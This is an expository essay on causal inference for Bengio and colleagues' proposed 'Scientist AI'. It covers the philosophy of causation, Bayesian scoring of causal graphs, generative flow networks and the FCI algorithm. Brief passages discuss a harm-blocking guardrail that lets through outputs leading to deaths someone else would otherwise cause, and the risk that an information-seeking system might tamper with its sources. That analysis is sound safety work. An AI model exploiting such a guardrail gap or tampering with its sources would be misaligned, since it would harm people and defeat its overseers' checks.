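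Woodward's and Pearl's approaches give different results when a question has no clear meaning. In his encyclopedia entry, Woodward gives the example of a variable with the values lizard, kitten and raven. We have no coherent idea of what it would be to change a raven into a kitten, so on Woodward's view there is no intervention and being a raven causes nothing. Under Pearl's rule, we would set the variable and get an answer. In the 2026 Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues give every valid statement a mechanism, so applying Pearl's rule to any statement could produce precise probabilities for meaningless questions. The system would need some way to recognize such questions.

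### Physics without causes, and causes as an agent's perspective

Bertrand Russell argued in *On the Notion of Cause* (1913) that advanced physics has no use for causes. The equations of gravitation relate the positions and accelerations of bodies, and they can be used to calculate the past from the future as well as the future from the past. Nothing in them marks one state as the cause and another as the effect. The philosopher John Norton argued in *Causation as Folk Science* (2003) that nobody has found a principle of causality that all of science obeys. His best-known example is a particle resting on top of a dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the particle to start sliding at any moment without anything to set it off. Norton still thinks causal talk is useful within limited domains.

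Philosophers of physics still disagree. Mathias Frisch, for example, has argued that classical theories such as electromagnetism make extensive use of causal concepts. Even if Russell was right, causal models of hospitals would still work as before. The 2026 design assumes that some program gives the true probabilities, not that causes exist at the most fundamental level.

Pearl makes a related point that is harder to set aside. If a model includes the whole universe, he writes, causality disappears because nothing is left outside to intervene. The causal models in the 2026 design cover all statements, including those about the system's own forecasts. Replacing an equation is still mathematically possible, as Reutlinger observes about setting the state of the universe, but a physical intervention must come from a part of the world that is independent enough of the rest. Developers could arrange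 this for forecasts by letting a random number decide which one the system releases in a test.

Price thinks causation reflects the perspective of an agent, who treats the past as settled and present choices as open. Lange and Kording take a similar view on practical grounds. They describe causality as a way for a limited agent to model the world usefully, even if everything is predetermined. Woodward replies that the Moon would cause tides even in a world without agents.

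Price's view can apply to a Scientist AI even though the system is supposed to have no goals. Its users do act and will ask what would follow from the choices open to them, and it can answer from their perspective without having one of its own. The dispute between Price and Woodward is therefore about what the word "cause" means, and the system's answers would be the same either way.

### Mechanisms that cannot change separately

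In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) argues that causal systems generally aren't modular, and gives a toaster as an example. Heat expands a sensor, which closes a circuit. An electromagnet then pulls a catch, freeing a lever that moves the toast rack and breaks the circuit. A bolt joins the rack to the lever, so nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster is intact. Cartwright also imagines a bomb that nobody can defuse, because its parts are sealed in a vacuum and any attempt to reach one disturbs them all. If causation requires modularity, either such a bomb is impossible or nothing inside it causes anything.

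The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies that each effect has some helping or disturbing factors of its own, and that the bolt might be one. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes the device this particular toaster. In her view, it explains why the toaster's causal laws hold and is not another cause within those laws.

Cartwright's main target is the claim that every effect has a separate cause through which it can vary. Pearl's SCMs instead require that it be possible to replace one law in a system and leave the others unchanged. Cartwright sees no reason to assume that this is always possible, but does not pursue the point in the paper. In an SCM of the toaster, replacing the rack's equation amounts to removing the bolt. Whether the other parts would then work as before is a factual question. Without the weight of the rack, the lever might move faster and break the circuit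 sooner, and a model that omits the weight would then give a wrong answer. This objection therefore matters to any system that applies the replacement rule everywhere.

Modularity also helps justify d-separation, which relies on the causal Markov condition that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. Hausman and Woodward had tried to derive this condition from modularity. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), they accept that Cartwright exposed gaps in their argument and reformulate it.

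Cartwright also argues that we can learn about causes without surgical interventions. If handing out a pill raises the recovery rate by 15 points, and the expectation of getting better accounts for 5 of them, the drug accounts for the other 10, assuming the two effects add. We can subtract the effect of expectation as long as we know its size. Drug trials apply this idea by giving the control group a dummy pill that raises expectations equally, rather than by trying to give the drug without raising expectations.

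Lange and Kording describe a ring of dominoes in which each one can knock over either neighbour. The direction of the arrows depends on which domino someone pushes and which way, so no single DAG over the dominoes covers every case. Colliding billiard balls raise a similar problem, because one observer sees ball A launch ball B while another, who was moving along with A, sees B launch A. A DAG can represent the collision accurately if it has separate variables for each ball's position and velocity at each moment, but Lange and Kording find this cumbersome. The 2026 design allows this solution because its statements can carry dates, but the solution multiplies the number of variables.

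### Many relations called "cause"

Cartwright concludes that causality is a loose cluster of relations, and that which ones matter depends on the purpose. Woodward answers that this would count against interventionism only if some other criterion, such as physical contact, clearly identified causes better in realistic cases, and that Cartwright offers no uncontroversial example of this. Pearl complains in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright* that Cartwright, in a later book, criticizes other people's ideas but rarely tells readers how they ought to think.

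Much of this is about the word "cause", but the choice of relation can also change what a system does. Suppose a gunman kills someone whom a second gunman would otherwise have shot. Preventing the first shot would not have saved the victim, so the first gunman made no difference to whether the victim died. Interventionists can still identify the first gunman as the cause, because if they hold fixed the fact that the second gunman did not shoot, the victim would have lived without the first shot.

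Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that blocks an output if releasing it would make a specified harm too much more likely than releasing nothing would. If an output led to a death that somebody else would otherwise have caused, the death would be equally likely either way, so the guardrail would let the output through. Developers who also want to block such outputs need a test based on a different causal question.

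### Higher and lower levels

Baumgartner applies Woodward's definitions to properties such as pain, which many philosophers think supervene on brain states: pain cannot change without the brain state changing, although the two are not identical. Suppose a brain state causes an arm to move. Since neither the pain nor the brain state causes the other, the brain state affects the arm by a path that does not go through pain. Woodward's fourth condition therefore requires an intervention on pain to be independent of the brain state. But anything that changes the pain also changes the brain state, so no such intervention is possible, and by Woodward's definitions pain does not cause the arm to move.

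Baumgartner rejects the conclusion and takes the argument as a reason to give up one of its premises. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) replies that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed, and that a property can be a cause without being identical to the states that realize it. *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle* treats causes as difference-makers, so whether the lower level excludes the higher depends on the facts of the case. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, the redness of a scarlet card makes the difference, because a crimson card would have had the same effect.

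It matters little for prediction whether pain or the brain state counts as the cause, as long as everyone agrees on what the arm will do. But Bengio and colleagues want theories such as physics and chemistry to coexist in one causal model. That model will contain many variables that are connected by definition, and treating them wrongly leads to wrong answers.

### Total cholesterol, and kilograms against pounds

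Total cholesterol is, in simplified form, the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. Suppose every 10 units of LDL raise a patient's risk of a heart attack by one percentage point, while HDL has no effect. A patient has 130 units of LDL and 50 of HDL, a total of 180. Raising the total to 200 adds two percentage points of risk if the increase is all LDL, and nothing if it is all HDL. Raising the total to 200 therefore has no single effect unless we specify how it is raised. Total cholesterol can still be a good predictor of heart attacks if most of its variation between people comes from LDL.

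An SCM may hide the ambiguity in "raising total cholesterol". Suppose LDL and HDL are the parents of the total, and LDL is a parent of heart attacks. Replacing the equation for the total with the value 200 then leaves LDL at 130 and the risk unchanged. The model would imply that raising total cholesterol is harmless, but the patient it describes is impossible, because an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 don't add up to 200. If the model instead has an arrow from the total to heart attacks, it gives a single effect for all ways of raising the total. A better model specifies which diet or drug would bring about the change.

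Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that interventionism puts too few constraints on the choice of variables. High-level and fine-grained variables can satisfy Woodward's conditions equally well, so we cannot use those conditions to decide whether to explain heart attacks by total cholesterol or by LDL. This is a practical gap for a system that may state hypotheses about anything.

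The two models of mass that the 2026 design cannot tell apart are simpler but also cause trouble. One has an arrow from kilograms to pounds, and the other has the arrow reversed. Suppose a lift has an alarm that sounds above 1,000 kg, and its load is 900 kg, or about 1,984 pounds. If the load weighed 2,300 pounds, or 1,043 kg, the alarm would certainly sound. The model with the arrow from pounds to kilograms predicts this, because setting the pounds to 2,300 changes the kilograms to 1,043. In the other model, the same intervention leaves the load at 900 kg and the alarm stays silent. A system that gave the two models equal probability and applied the standard replacement rule would therefore put the probability of an alarm at only 50%.

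No experiment can favour either model, because nobody can change a mass in pounds without changing it in kilograms. The two masses are the same quantity in different units, so a model should represent their relation as a constraint that every intervention must respect. By contrast, a trial could distinguish between the hospital's rival models by showing whether treatment helps or harms. Bengio and colleagues expect that they will eventually need a formalism that handles constraints and abstraction better, but their 2026 paper does not provide one.

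## Weighing rival causal models by Bayesian inference

When several causal models fit the data, a Scientist AI is supposed to keep them all and weight each by its posterior probability. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between two models are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities the models assign to the data. If both assign the data the same probability, the posterior odds equal the prior odds. This happens often with causal models, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help distinguish them.

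### Graphs that fit equally well

Two DAGs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that this can be tested quickly, because two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders. Two graphs have the same skeleton if their arrows join the same pairs of variables, whatever the arrows' direction. An unshielded collider is a variable with arrows from two others that have no arrow between them.

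When the hospital's doctors assign treatment by tossing a coin, the graph is S → R ← T. It has an unshielded collider at R, and no other graph is equivalent to it. The original hospital's graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it has no unshielded colliders. It is equivalent to the other five loop-free graphs that connect every pair.

So even when severity is recorded, the records fit all six graphs equally well. But the graphs imply different recovery rates if the hospital treated everyone. The rate is 65% in the three graphs where recovery comes before treatment, because treatment then has no effect on recovery. It is 58% in the two where treatment comes before both other variables, and 70% in the true graph. Anyone who knows that severity precedes treatment and treatment precedes recovery can rule out the other five graphs. The 2026 Scientist AI design does the same by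 forbidding causes that come later than their effects.

A method of scoring graphs is score equivalent if it always gives Markov equivalent graphs the same score. Bayesian scores have this property only if the priors on the graphs' parameters match. Suppose an analyst puts a uniform prior on every unknown probability in both X → Y and Y → X. After many records, with X equal to 1 in 50% of them and Y equal to 1 in 90%, Y → X is about 2.8 times as probable as X → Y. This difference comes entirely from the uniform priors, which express different beliefs about the two variables in each graph. The standard Bayesian scores avoid this by using matched priors.

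### Two coins

X and Y are fair coins that agree 90% of the time. In the model X → Y, X is tossed normally and Y copies it nine times in ten. In the model Y → X, the roles are reversed. Both models give probability 0.45 to each of the two matching results and 0.05 to each of the two mismatched results, so observing the coins cannot change the odds between the models.

The models disagree about what happens if someone sets X to 1. Y is then 1 with probability 0.9 under X → Y, but only 0.5 under Y → X, because setting X does not affect Y in that model. With equal priors, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.7, and it stays there even after a million passive observations because both models predict those observations equally well.

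A few experiments can strongly favor one model. Suppose someone sets X ten times and Y agrees nine times. The probability of this sequence is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, under X → Y, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, under Y → X. The odds become about 40 to 1 for X → Y, and the predicted probability that Y agrees when X is set rises from 0.7 to 0.89. If Y had agreed only five times, the odds would have been about 165 to 1 for Y → X.

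A third model has a hidden fair coin, U. X always equals U, and Y equals U nine times in ten. This gives the following rates of agreement between X and Y:

| Model | Nobody intervenes | Someone sets X | Someone sets Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Y → X | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| X ← U → Y | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Experiments that set only X can rule out X → Y, but they cannot distinguish Y → X from the hidden common cause, because setting X has no effect on Y in either model. Distinguishing them requires setting Y as well. Knowing that X was tossed before Y would rule out Y → X without an experiment, but the hidden cause would remain a rival to X → Y. If those two were equally probable, the answer would again be 0.7.

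Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a general limit of this kind in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They measure a model's error as the share of permitted interventions whose result it gets wrong. For any method that learns from passive data alone, the worst-case expected error is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the data perfectly. If the disagreement concerns situations that never occur without an intervention, more passive data does not lower this bound.

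They also show the problem in neural networks trained on images of handwritten digits whose ink colour tracked digit size. After 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit in an image, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes 26% of the time. Labels based on colour differed from the shape-based labels just as often.

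### Computing the posterior

In the coin example, each model came with its numbers filled in. Usually a graph leaves them open, and its score has to average over the possible values. The posterior probability of a graph G given data D is

P(G | D) ∝ P(G) × P(D | G), where P(D | G) = ∫ P(D | G, θ) P(θ | G) dθ

θ stands for the parameters of the graph's mechanisms. P(D | G), the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data averaged over the prior for θ. A graph with more arrows has more parameters to fit and spreads its probability over more possible datasets, so its marginal likelihood is lower than that of a simpler graph that fits the data equally well, even without a separate rule favouring simplicity.

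For example, if 100 records of two coins are spread evenly over the four possible results, then with uniform priors the graph with no arrow is about four times as probable as X → Y, although X → Y can represent independent coins too. If the coins instead agree in 90 of the records, and both the agreements and the ten disagreements are evenly divided between their two possible results, X → Y is almost 10¹⁵ times as probable as no arrow. That is enough to establish that the coins are connected, but Y → X is exactly as probable as X → Y, and no number of such records would establish the direction.

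There are three DAGs to score with two variables, 25 with three, 29,281 with five, and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ with ten. A computer that scored a billion graphs per second would take more than 130 years to score all the ten-variable ones.

The usual alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts with a graph and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as adding or removing an arrow. It accepts or rejects each change so that, in the long run, the time it spends at each graph is proportional to that graph's posterior probability.

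Convergence can take a very long time. After the 90 agreements, a chain that could only add or remove arrows would essentially never get from X → Y to Y → X, because it would have to pass through the empty graph. Its samples would then imply near-certainty about the arrow's direction, which the data cannot determine. A chain that can also reverse arrows avoids this problem, but in larger graphs it can still get stuck where no single change is enough to escape.

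### Building graphs one arrow at a time

A generative flow network builds each sample from scratch. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, start with a graph that has no arrows. At every step, a neural network gives a probability of stopping and a probability of adding each arrow that would not create a loop. Training pushes these probabilities towards the following condition for every graph G and every graph G′ that has one more arrow:

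R(G′) × P_B(G | G′) × P(stop | G) = R(G) × P(G′ | G) × P(stop | G′)

R is the prior times the marginal likelihood. P_B is a fixed probability for undoing the step, for example 1/k if G′ has k arrows. If the condition holds everywhere, the network produces each graph with probability proportional to R, without anyone having to sum R over all graphs. Adding an arrow changes the score of only the variable at its head, so computing the ratio of R(G′) to R(G) takes little computation.

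In the coin example, let R be 1 for each graph with an arrow and r for the empty graph. The condition holds if the network stops immediately with probability r / (2 + r) and adds each of the two arrows with probability 1 / (2 + r). Since r is tiny, about half the samples are X → Y and about half are Y → X, and the sampler never has to cross from one to the other.

The method needs a marginal likelihood that is easy to compute, which limits it to simple mechanisms such as linear ones. Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters with a Single Generative Flow Network*, remove this limit by sampling the graph G first and then the parameters θ of its mechanisms. Their network therefore needs only the likelihood P(D | G, θ), which is easy to compute even when the mechanisms are neural networks.

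With five variables, there are only 29,281 possible graphs, so researchers can compute the exact posterior and check the results against it. In the 2022 tests, the estimated probabilities of individual arrows correlated strongly with the exact ones. In the 2023 tests, on 20 datasets of 100 observations each, this correlation was 0.998, compared with 0.819 for the best competing method and less than 0.1 for two versions of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

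With 20 variables, there is no exact answer to compare against. The 2022 method recovered the graphs that had generated the data about as well as its competitors did. The 2023 method predicted new data better than all the others when the mechanisms were linear, and about as well as the others when the mechanisms were neural networks.

Inferring causal graphs from real data was harder. In 2022, Deleu and colleagues used measurements of 11 proteins in 853 immune cells and compared the inferred graphs with a 17-arrow graph that biologists had published. Their method had a 0.541 chance of giving an arrow in the published graph a higher probability than one absent from that graph, where guessing gives 0.5. The other six methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548. The sampled graphs differed from the published one by about 23 arrows on average, whereas a graph with no arrows would have differed by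 17. Deleu and colleagues note that the published graph may itself be wrong or incomplete.

A second test combined 5,400 measurements from nine conditions, six of them interventions on the cells. The score was 0.700, against 0.665 for Markov chain Monte Carlo. The exact posterior's arrow probabilities, which other researchers had already calculated for this dataset, score 0.816. Some of the remaining error therefore came from the sampler. The rest came from the data and the modelling assumptions, so a better sampler would not remove it.

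On the largest problem in the 2023 paper, with 61 genes and 2,628 observations, the flow network predicted new data much better than Markov chain Monte Carlo, but on 4,200 protein measurements it predicted slightly worse. With the full protein dataset, it also underestimated the posterior probabilities of the models it sampled, though much less so when Deleu and colleagues reduced the data to 100 measurements. More data concentrate the posterior on a few graphs, which makes it harder to approximate. That is a concern for a Scientist AI, which would learn from far more data.

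The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) calls the method an ideal fit for DAGs because a DAG breaks down naturally into separate arrows. The hypotheses of a Scientist AI are much larger and less regular than DAGs. Bengio and colleagues (2025) compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, because a network in training learns how good a theory is only by trying it, and it may never try the best one. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least won't overlook those.

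### If the right model is missing

The 2026 design assumes that at least one program in its hypothesis class gives the true probabilities. Bengio and colleagues support this with the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a program can carry out any step-by-step calculation. The class could then include every known scientific model, but this doesn't prove that it contains an exactly correct model of everything people can describe. A real system will also consider only a small part of the class, so it may miss the correct model even if the class contains one.

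Suppose the model with the hidden coin U is true, but the system considers only X → Y and Y → X. Someone sets X ten times, and Y agrees five times, which is typical. The odds are now 165 to 1 for Y → X, and the system confidently predicts that setting Y will affect X. Someone then sets Y ten times, and X also agrees five times. The odds return to even, where they started. The posterior doesn't show that both models are wrong, because it only compares them with each other.

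Checking the predictions does reveal the problem. Each model predicted about nine agreements in one of the two series, and five or fewer would happen only about once in 600 attempts. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) builds a system around such checks. The system keeps a small pool of detailed models, many with latent variables, and weights them by prior and marginal likelihood. When the best model predicts badly, a language model proposes new ones, which are weighted in the same way as the old.

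In one of Murphy's benchmarks, the task is to find the law that governs the speed of a simulated chemical reaction. In one example, the system found the correct formula with 15 experiments and an error of 0.002, below the pass mark of 0.05. In another, the true speed was a power of the concentration, but the system chose a formula in which the speed levels off at high concentrations. Its error was 0.115, while a competing system achieved 0.018 with a clumsier formula. Adding models on demand makes it less likely that the right one is missing, but the system can still accept a wrong one.

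Khanzadeh and colleagues use a stricter procedure, which runs an intervention on which the remaining models disagree, discards the models that the result contradicts, and repeats this until the remaining models agree on the result of every permitted intervention. If the true model was among the candidates, those predictions are all correct. For the digit networks, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

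If the true model is not among the candidates, the guarantee can fail without warning. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested networks that bypassed an internal unit every candidate model relied on. Twenty random interventions showed that 69% of the resulting certificates were false. A Scientist AI could use the same safeguard by testing a few randomly chosen predictions, even when all its hypotheses agree on them.

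### What "informative data" guarantees

The design also requires the data to be informative, which is defined in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. As the dataset grows, its mutual information with the correct causal model must approach that of all the observable variables together.

This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only directly observed variables that have some chance of entering the dataset, and whatever follows from them. If nobody will ever set either coin, the results of doing so are not among the observables. Endless passive records would then satisfy the requirement and still leave X → Y and Y → X at their prior odds. The requirement guarantees that the system will eventually use the available evidence, but that evidence may not settle the questions people ask.

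### Short descriptions

When passive data fit two models equally well, the prior determines the odds between them. Each extra bit of description halves a model's prior probability, so if Y → X takes one more bit to write than X → Y, the odds will stay at 2 to 1 in favor of X → Y, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) will be 0.77 instead of 0.7. If Y → X takes ten more bits, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the probability is 0.90. Even the ten trials with five agreements would then leave X → Y ahead by about 6 to 1.

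A model's description length depends on the programming language used, but its lengths in two languages can't differ by more than the length of a translator between them. Data that keep favouring one model eventually outweigh this difference. The difference remains, however, when no available data can separate the models. This particularly affects models with hidden common causes, because an extra variable usually takes more bits to describe.

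In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language important but leave it open. Shorter descriptions tend to point in the true causal direction only under further assumptions about mechanisms. Without those assumptions, a cautious system should check how much its answer changes under other reasonable priors. In the coin example, reporting a range from 0.5 to 0.9 would be more informative than reporting 0.77.

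### Learning causes without acting

A common objection to the Scientist AI is that a system that never acts cannot learn what causes what. Correlations don't settle the direction of causation, as the coin example shows, whereas reinforcement learning, the training method Bengio most wants to avoid, lets a system try things and see what happens. On this view, a Scientist AI could at best collect causal claims people have already made, and would fall behind systems that are free to explore.

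The objection is correct that passive records alone are not enough, but an AI can have data about actions without taking those actions itself. The ten coin trials shift the odds by a factor of 40 no matter who set X. A Scientist AI's data would include the results of many experiments that people have carried out, and it could combine these with assumptions, such as that causes precede their effects.

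The system needs to know that somebody really intervened. Suppose there is an even chance that a supposed series of experiments only recorded how the coins landed without intervention. Nine agreements out of ten would then be easy to explain under Y → X too, and the odds for X → Y would fall from 40 to 1 to about 2 to 1. A reader has to judge from the report whether anyone intervened, which the experimenter usually knows already.

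Existing experiments also won't answer every question, so Bengio and colleagues want the system to propose new ones for people to run. It would favour those with a high expected information gain, the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about the theories. If X → Y and Y → X are equally probable, a single trial that sets X yields 0.15 bits on average, out of the one bit needed to settle the question, while another passive record yields nothing. Once trials have nearly ruled out X → Y, leaving Y → X and the hidden coin, setting X again yields almost nothing on average and setting Y yields 0.15 bits.

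For real theories, there are too many possible experiments to score them all. Bengio and colleagues would train one network to estimate the information gain and a flow network to propose experiments that score well. The system would create synthetic training cases by sampling a theory from its posterior and predicting what an experiment would show if that theory were true, so the experiment generator could be trained without running real experiments. The researchers recognize that a system seeking information might tamper with its sources, and they would exclude such plans and screen the proposals for danger.

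Choosing experiments is hard even in principle. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if each experiment has a yes-or-no result, telling 1,000 groups of models apart takes at least ten experiments in the worst case. Finding out whether any affordable experiment would distinguish the remaining models is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. But decisions don't always require the full causal graph. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows how to discard interventions that cannot be the best choice under any graph that fits the evidence, including graphs with hidden common causes.

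The objection still holds only for speed. Across the three main benchmarks, Murphy's system chose 4, 8 or 22 experiments per problem, using the earlier results to choose each one, and it could run them immediately because they were simulations. In the 2026 Scientist AI design by Bengio and colleagues, new observations can be added only in a later training run. People would have to approve an experiment, carry it out and record the result before the system could learn from it. In the meantime, an AI that acts for itself could repeat this cycle many times, at least in fields where experiments are quick and cheap.

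## Finding causes when common causes may be unmeasured

The model with the hidden coin U could be tested against its rivals because it was already on the list. With real records, researchers rarely know how many common causes are missing or which variables they affect. Many methods that search for a DAG avoid this problem by assuming causal sufficiency, which means the data include every common cause of the measured variables. A well-known example is the PC algorithm, which infers a graph from the conditional independences in the data.

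Suppose a clinic records stained fingers, coughing and itchy eyes. Smoking causes stained fingers and coughing, and pollen causes coughing and itchy eyes, but the clinic records neither smoking nor pollen. Stained fingers and itchy eyes are then independent, but each correlates with coughing. The only DAG over the three recorded variables that implies exactly this pattern has arrows from stained fingers and itchy eyes to coughing. The PC algorithm therefore wrongly outputs stained fingers and itchy eyes as causes of coughing. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2011) uses a graph of this shape to show that the error occurs even when every independence is known exactly.

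Sometimes no DAG over the measured variables fits. Richardson and Spirtes (2002), in *Ancestral Graph Markov Models*, describe two successive randomized treatments, T1 and T2, with outcomes Y1 and Y2. Each treatment affects only its own outcome, and the patient's unrecorded health affects both outcomes. T1 and Y2 are independent but become dependent once Y1 is known, so Y1 must be a collider with an arrow from Y2. The same reasoning about T2 and Y1 requires an arrow from Y1 to Y2, and a DAG can't contain both arrows. An analyst who considered only DAGs that respect the order in time would add an arrow from T1 to Y2, which hides the fact that the first treatment has no effect on the second outcome.

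The analyst could instead include hidden variables in the models. But Richardson and Spirtes point out that a model could contain any number of them, so there are infinitely many candidate models, and the data don't always determine a candidate's parameters. They proposed a type of graph that shows only the recorded variables but allows for the effects of hidden ones. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that reconstructing the hidden variables themselves is a separate aim that requires further assumptions.

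### Ancestral graphs

In a maximal ancestral graph, or MAG, an edge joins two recorded variables if no set of other recorded variables makes them independent. A → B means that A causes B, perhaps through other variables. A ↔ B means that neither causes the other, so they must have a hidden common cause. The graph for the two treatments is T1 → Y1 ↔ Y2 ← T2. Unlike an arrow in a DAG, A → B in a MAG leaves open whether A and B also have a hidden common cause.

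"Ancestral" means that a variable with an arrowhead at its end of an edge is never a cause, or ancestor, of the variable at the other end. "Maximal" means that every missing edge corresponds to some independence. Independences follow from the graph by the same rule as d-separation, where a variable is a collider on a path if both of its edges on that path have arrowheads pointing at it.

Each MAG represents infinitely many DAGs with hidden variables, and several MAGs can imply the same independences. A partial ancestral graph, or PAG, summarizes all the MAGs that imply the same independences. Each end of an edge in the PAG has an arrowhead or a tail (an end without an arrowhead) if that mark is the same in all of those MAGs, and a circle if it differs between them.

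| Edge in a PAG | Meaning, if there is no selection bias |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and a hidden variable causes both |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A; A may cause B, a hidden variable may cause both, or both may be true |
| A o–o B | The independences don't settle whether A causes B, B causes A or neither |

The clinic's PAG is stained fingers o→ coughing ←o itchy eyes. It correctly implies that coughing causes neither stained fingers nor itchy eyes, but it doesn't show whether either of them causes coughing.

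### The FCI algorithm

The standard method for finding a PAG is Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) dates to 1995. The following example is simplified from Zhang's *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs* (2008). A is a person's income, B is whether the person's parents smoked, C is whether the person smokes, and D is whether the person has lung cancer. The true graph is A → C ← B with C → D, and the person's unrecorded profession affects both income and smoking.

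1. FCI joins every pair of variables by an o–o edge. It then removes an edge if a test finds the two variables independent, either outright or given some of the current neighbours of one of them. Income and parents' smoking are independent outright. Each is independent of lung cancer given the person's own smoking. This leaves the edges A–C, B–C and C–D.
2. FCI looks for a variable joined to two others that are not joined to each other. If the test that separated those two did not hold the middle variable fixed, the middle variable is a collider. A and B were independent without fixing C, so the algorithm draws A o→ C ←o B. A and D became independent only given C, so C is not a collider between them.
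3. FCI tests the remaining edges again, this time given subsets of a wider set called Possible-D-SEP. The set contains every variable that a path connects to one end of the edge, provided that each variable along the way is a collider or forms a triangle with its two neighbours on the path. In this example, the extra tests remove nothing.
4. FCI erases the arrowheads and finds the colliders again, because step 3 may have removed some edges.
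5. FCI applies a set of orientation rules until none of them changes anything. One rule uses the fact that a variable that is not a collider between two others must cause at least one of them. C therefore causes A or D. The arrowhead at C on the edge from A means that C does not cause A, so C causes D.

The result is A o→ C ←o B and C → D. FCI has found from passive records that smoking causes lung cancer, without assuming that the records include every common cause. It did not determine whether income affects smoking.

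The pattern also excludes a hidden common cause of smoking and lung cancer. If there were one, smoking would be a collider between income and that hidden cause. Holding smoking fixed would then make income and lung cancer dependent, so step 1 would not have separated them. Zhang calls an arrow "visible" if the graph excludes a hidden common cause in this way. Without selection bias, the effect of smoking then equals the observed difference. If 15% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer, then 15% of people would get it if everyone smoked, and 1% would if no one did.

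Step 3 is necessary because of hidden variables. In a DAG without hidden variables, two variables not joined by an arrow are independent given the direct causes of one of them, so it is enough to test sets of neighbours. Colombo and colleagues give an example with five recorded and two hidden variables, in which the first and last recorded variables are independent only given all three of the others, and one of those three is not a neighbour of either.

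*Bayesian network structure learning with causal effects* (2020) notes that the original algorithm had four orientation rules and that Zhang extended them to ten. In *On the completeness of orientation rules for causal discovery*, Zhang (2008) proved that the extended set is complete. For every circle that remains, some MAG with the same independences has a tail there and another has an arrowhead, so no further rule could resolve that circle from the independences alone.

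With only two correlated variables, FCI returns X o–o Y, which leaves the direction undetermined. For the two coins, this result is compatible with X → Y, Y → X, the hidden coin, and models in which X affects Y and a hidden cause affects both. If the two variables are independent, FCI's output implies that neither causes the other.

Knowing the order of variables in time helps identify causes. In *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) consider three variables measured in the order X, Y, Z, where X and Z are independent given Y and there are no other independences. Y is not a collider, so it causes X or Z. It came too late to cause X, so it causes Z. The 2026 design's rule about time order would let a Scientist AI reason in the same way. *Sound and Complete Causal Identification with Latent Variables Given Local Background Knowledge*, by Wang, Qin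 and Zhou, gives complete orientation rules for a more general case, in which experiments or experts have settled some of the marks around particular variables.

### Selection bias

Selection bias arises when the variables under study affect which cases enter the data. For example, in the hospital where a coin toss decides who gets treatment, severity and treatment are correlated among patients still on the ward because both affect who recovers and leaves.

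FCI allows for this by giving the marks weaker meanings. A tail at A on the edge between A and B means that A causes either B or something that affects which cases enter the data. An arrowhead at A means that A causes neither. In the smoking example, the arrowhead at C means that smoking does not affect which cases enter the data, so the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer still holds.

*Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) addresses selection after an intervention, for example when patients drop out of a trial. Its algorithm, F-FCI, combines observational and experimental data to distinguish causal relations, hidden common causes and selection, as far as the data allow. Published research is a selected sample too. If journals accept studies that are large or surprising, small published studies will tend to be surprising,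 even if size and surprise are unrelated among all studies. A Scientist AI that learns from the literature would have to model which studies get published.

### Effects that cancel

The smoking records also fit other models, as the causal hierarchy theorem implies. In one such model, a single hidden variable sets all four recorded variables, smoking has no effect on cancer, and the independences arise only because numbers in the model match exactly. FCI excludes this model by assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from effects that happen to cancel.

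Robins and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails. Smoking raises a measure of disease by 0.72 standard deviations for each standard deviation of smoking. A hidden factor raises smoking by 0.9 and lowers disease by 0.8. The correlation between smoking and disease is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so FCI would wrongly rule out smoking as a cause of disease.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that effects have probability zero of cancelling exactly if their strengths come from a smooth distribution. But cancellation isn't always a coincidence. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room's temperature nearly independent of the weather outside, although the weather affects it.

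With limited data, near-cancellation is also a problem. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common it is in linear models with normally distributed noise and no hidden variables. They generated random graphs with effect strengths drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. They then checked whether any correlation or partial correlation (a correlation with other variables held fixed) that the graph did not force to be zero was nevertheless below a threshold. For graphs with ten variables and two neighbours per variable on average, the results were:

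| Threshold | Share of models with a correlation below it | Records needed to detect a correlation of this size half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all | About 400 |
| 0.01 | About 90% | About 38,000 |
| 0.001 | About 70% | About 3.8 million |

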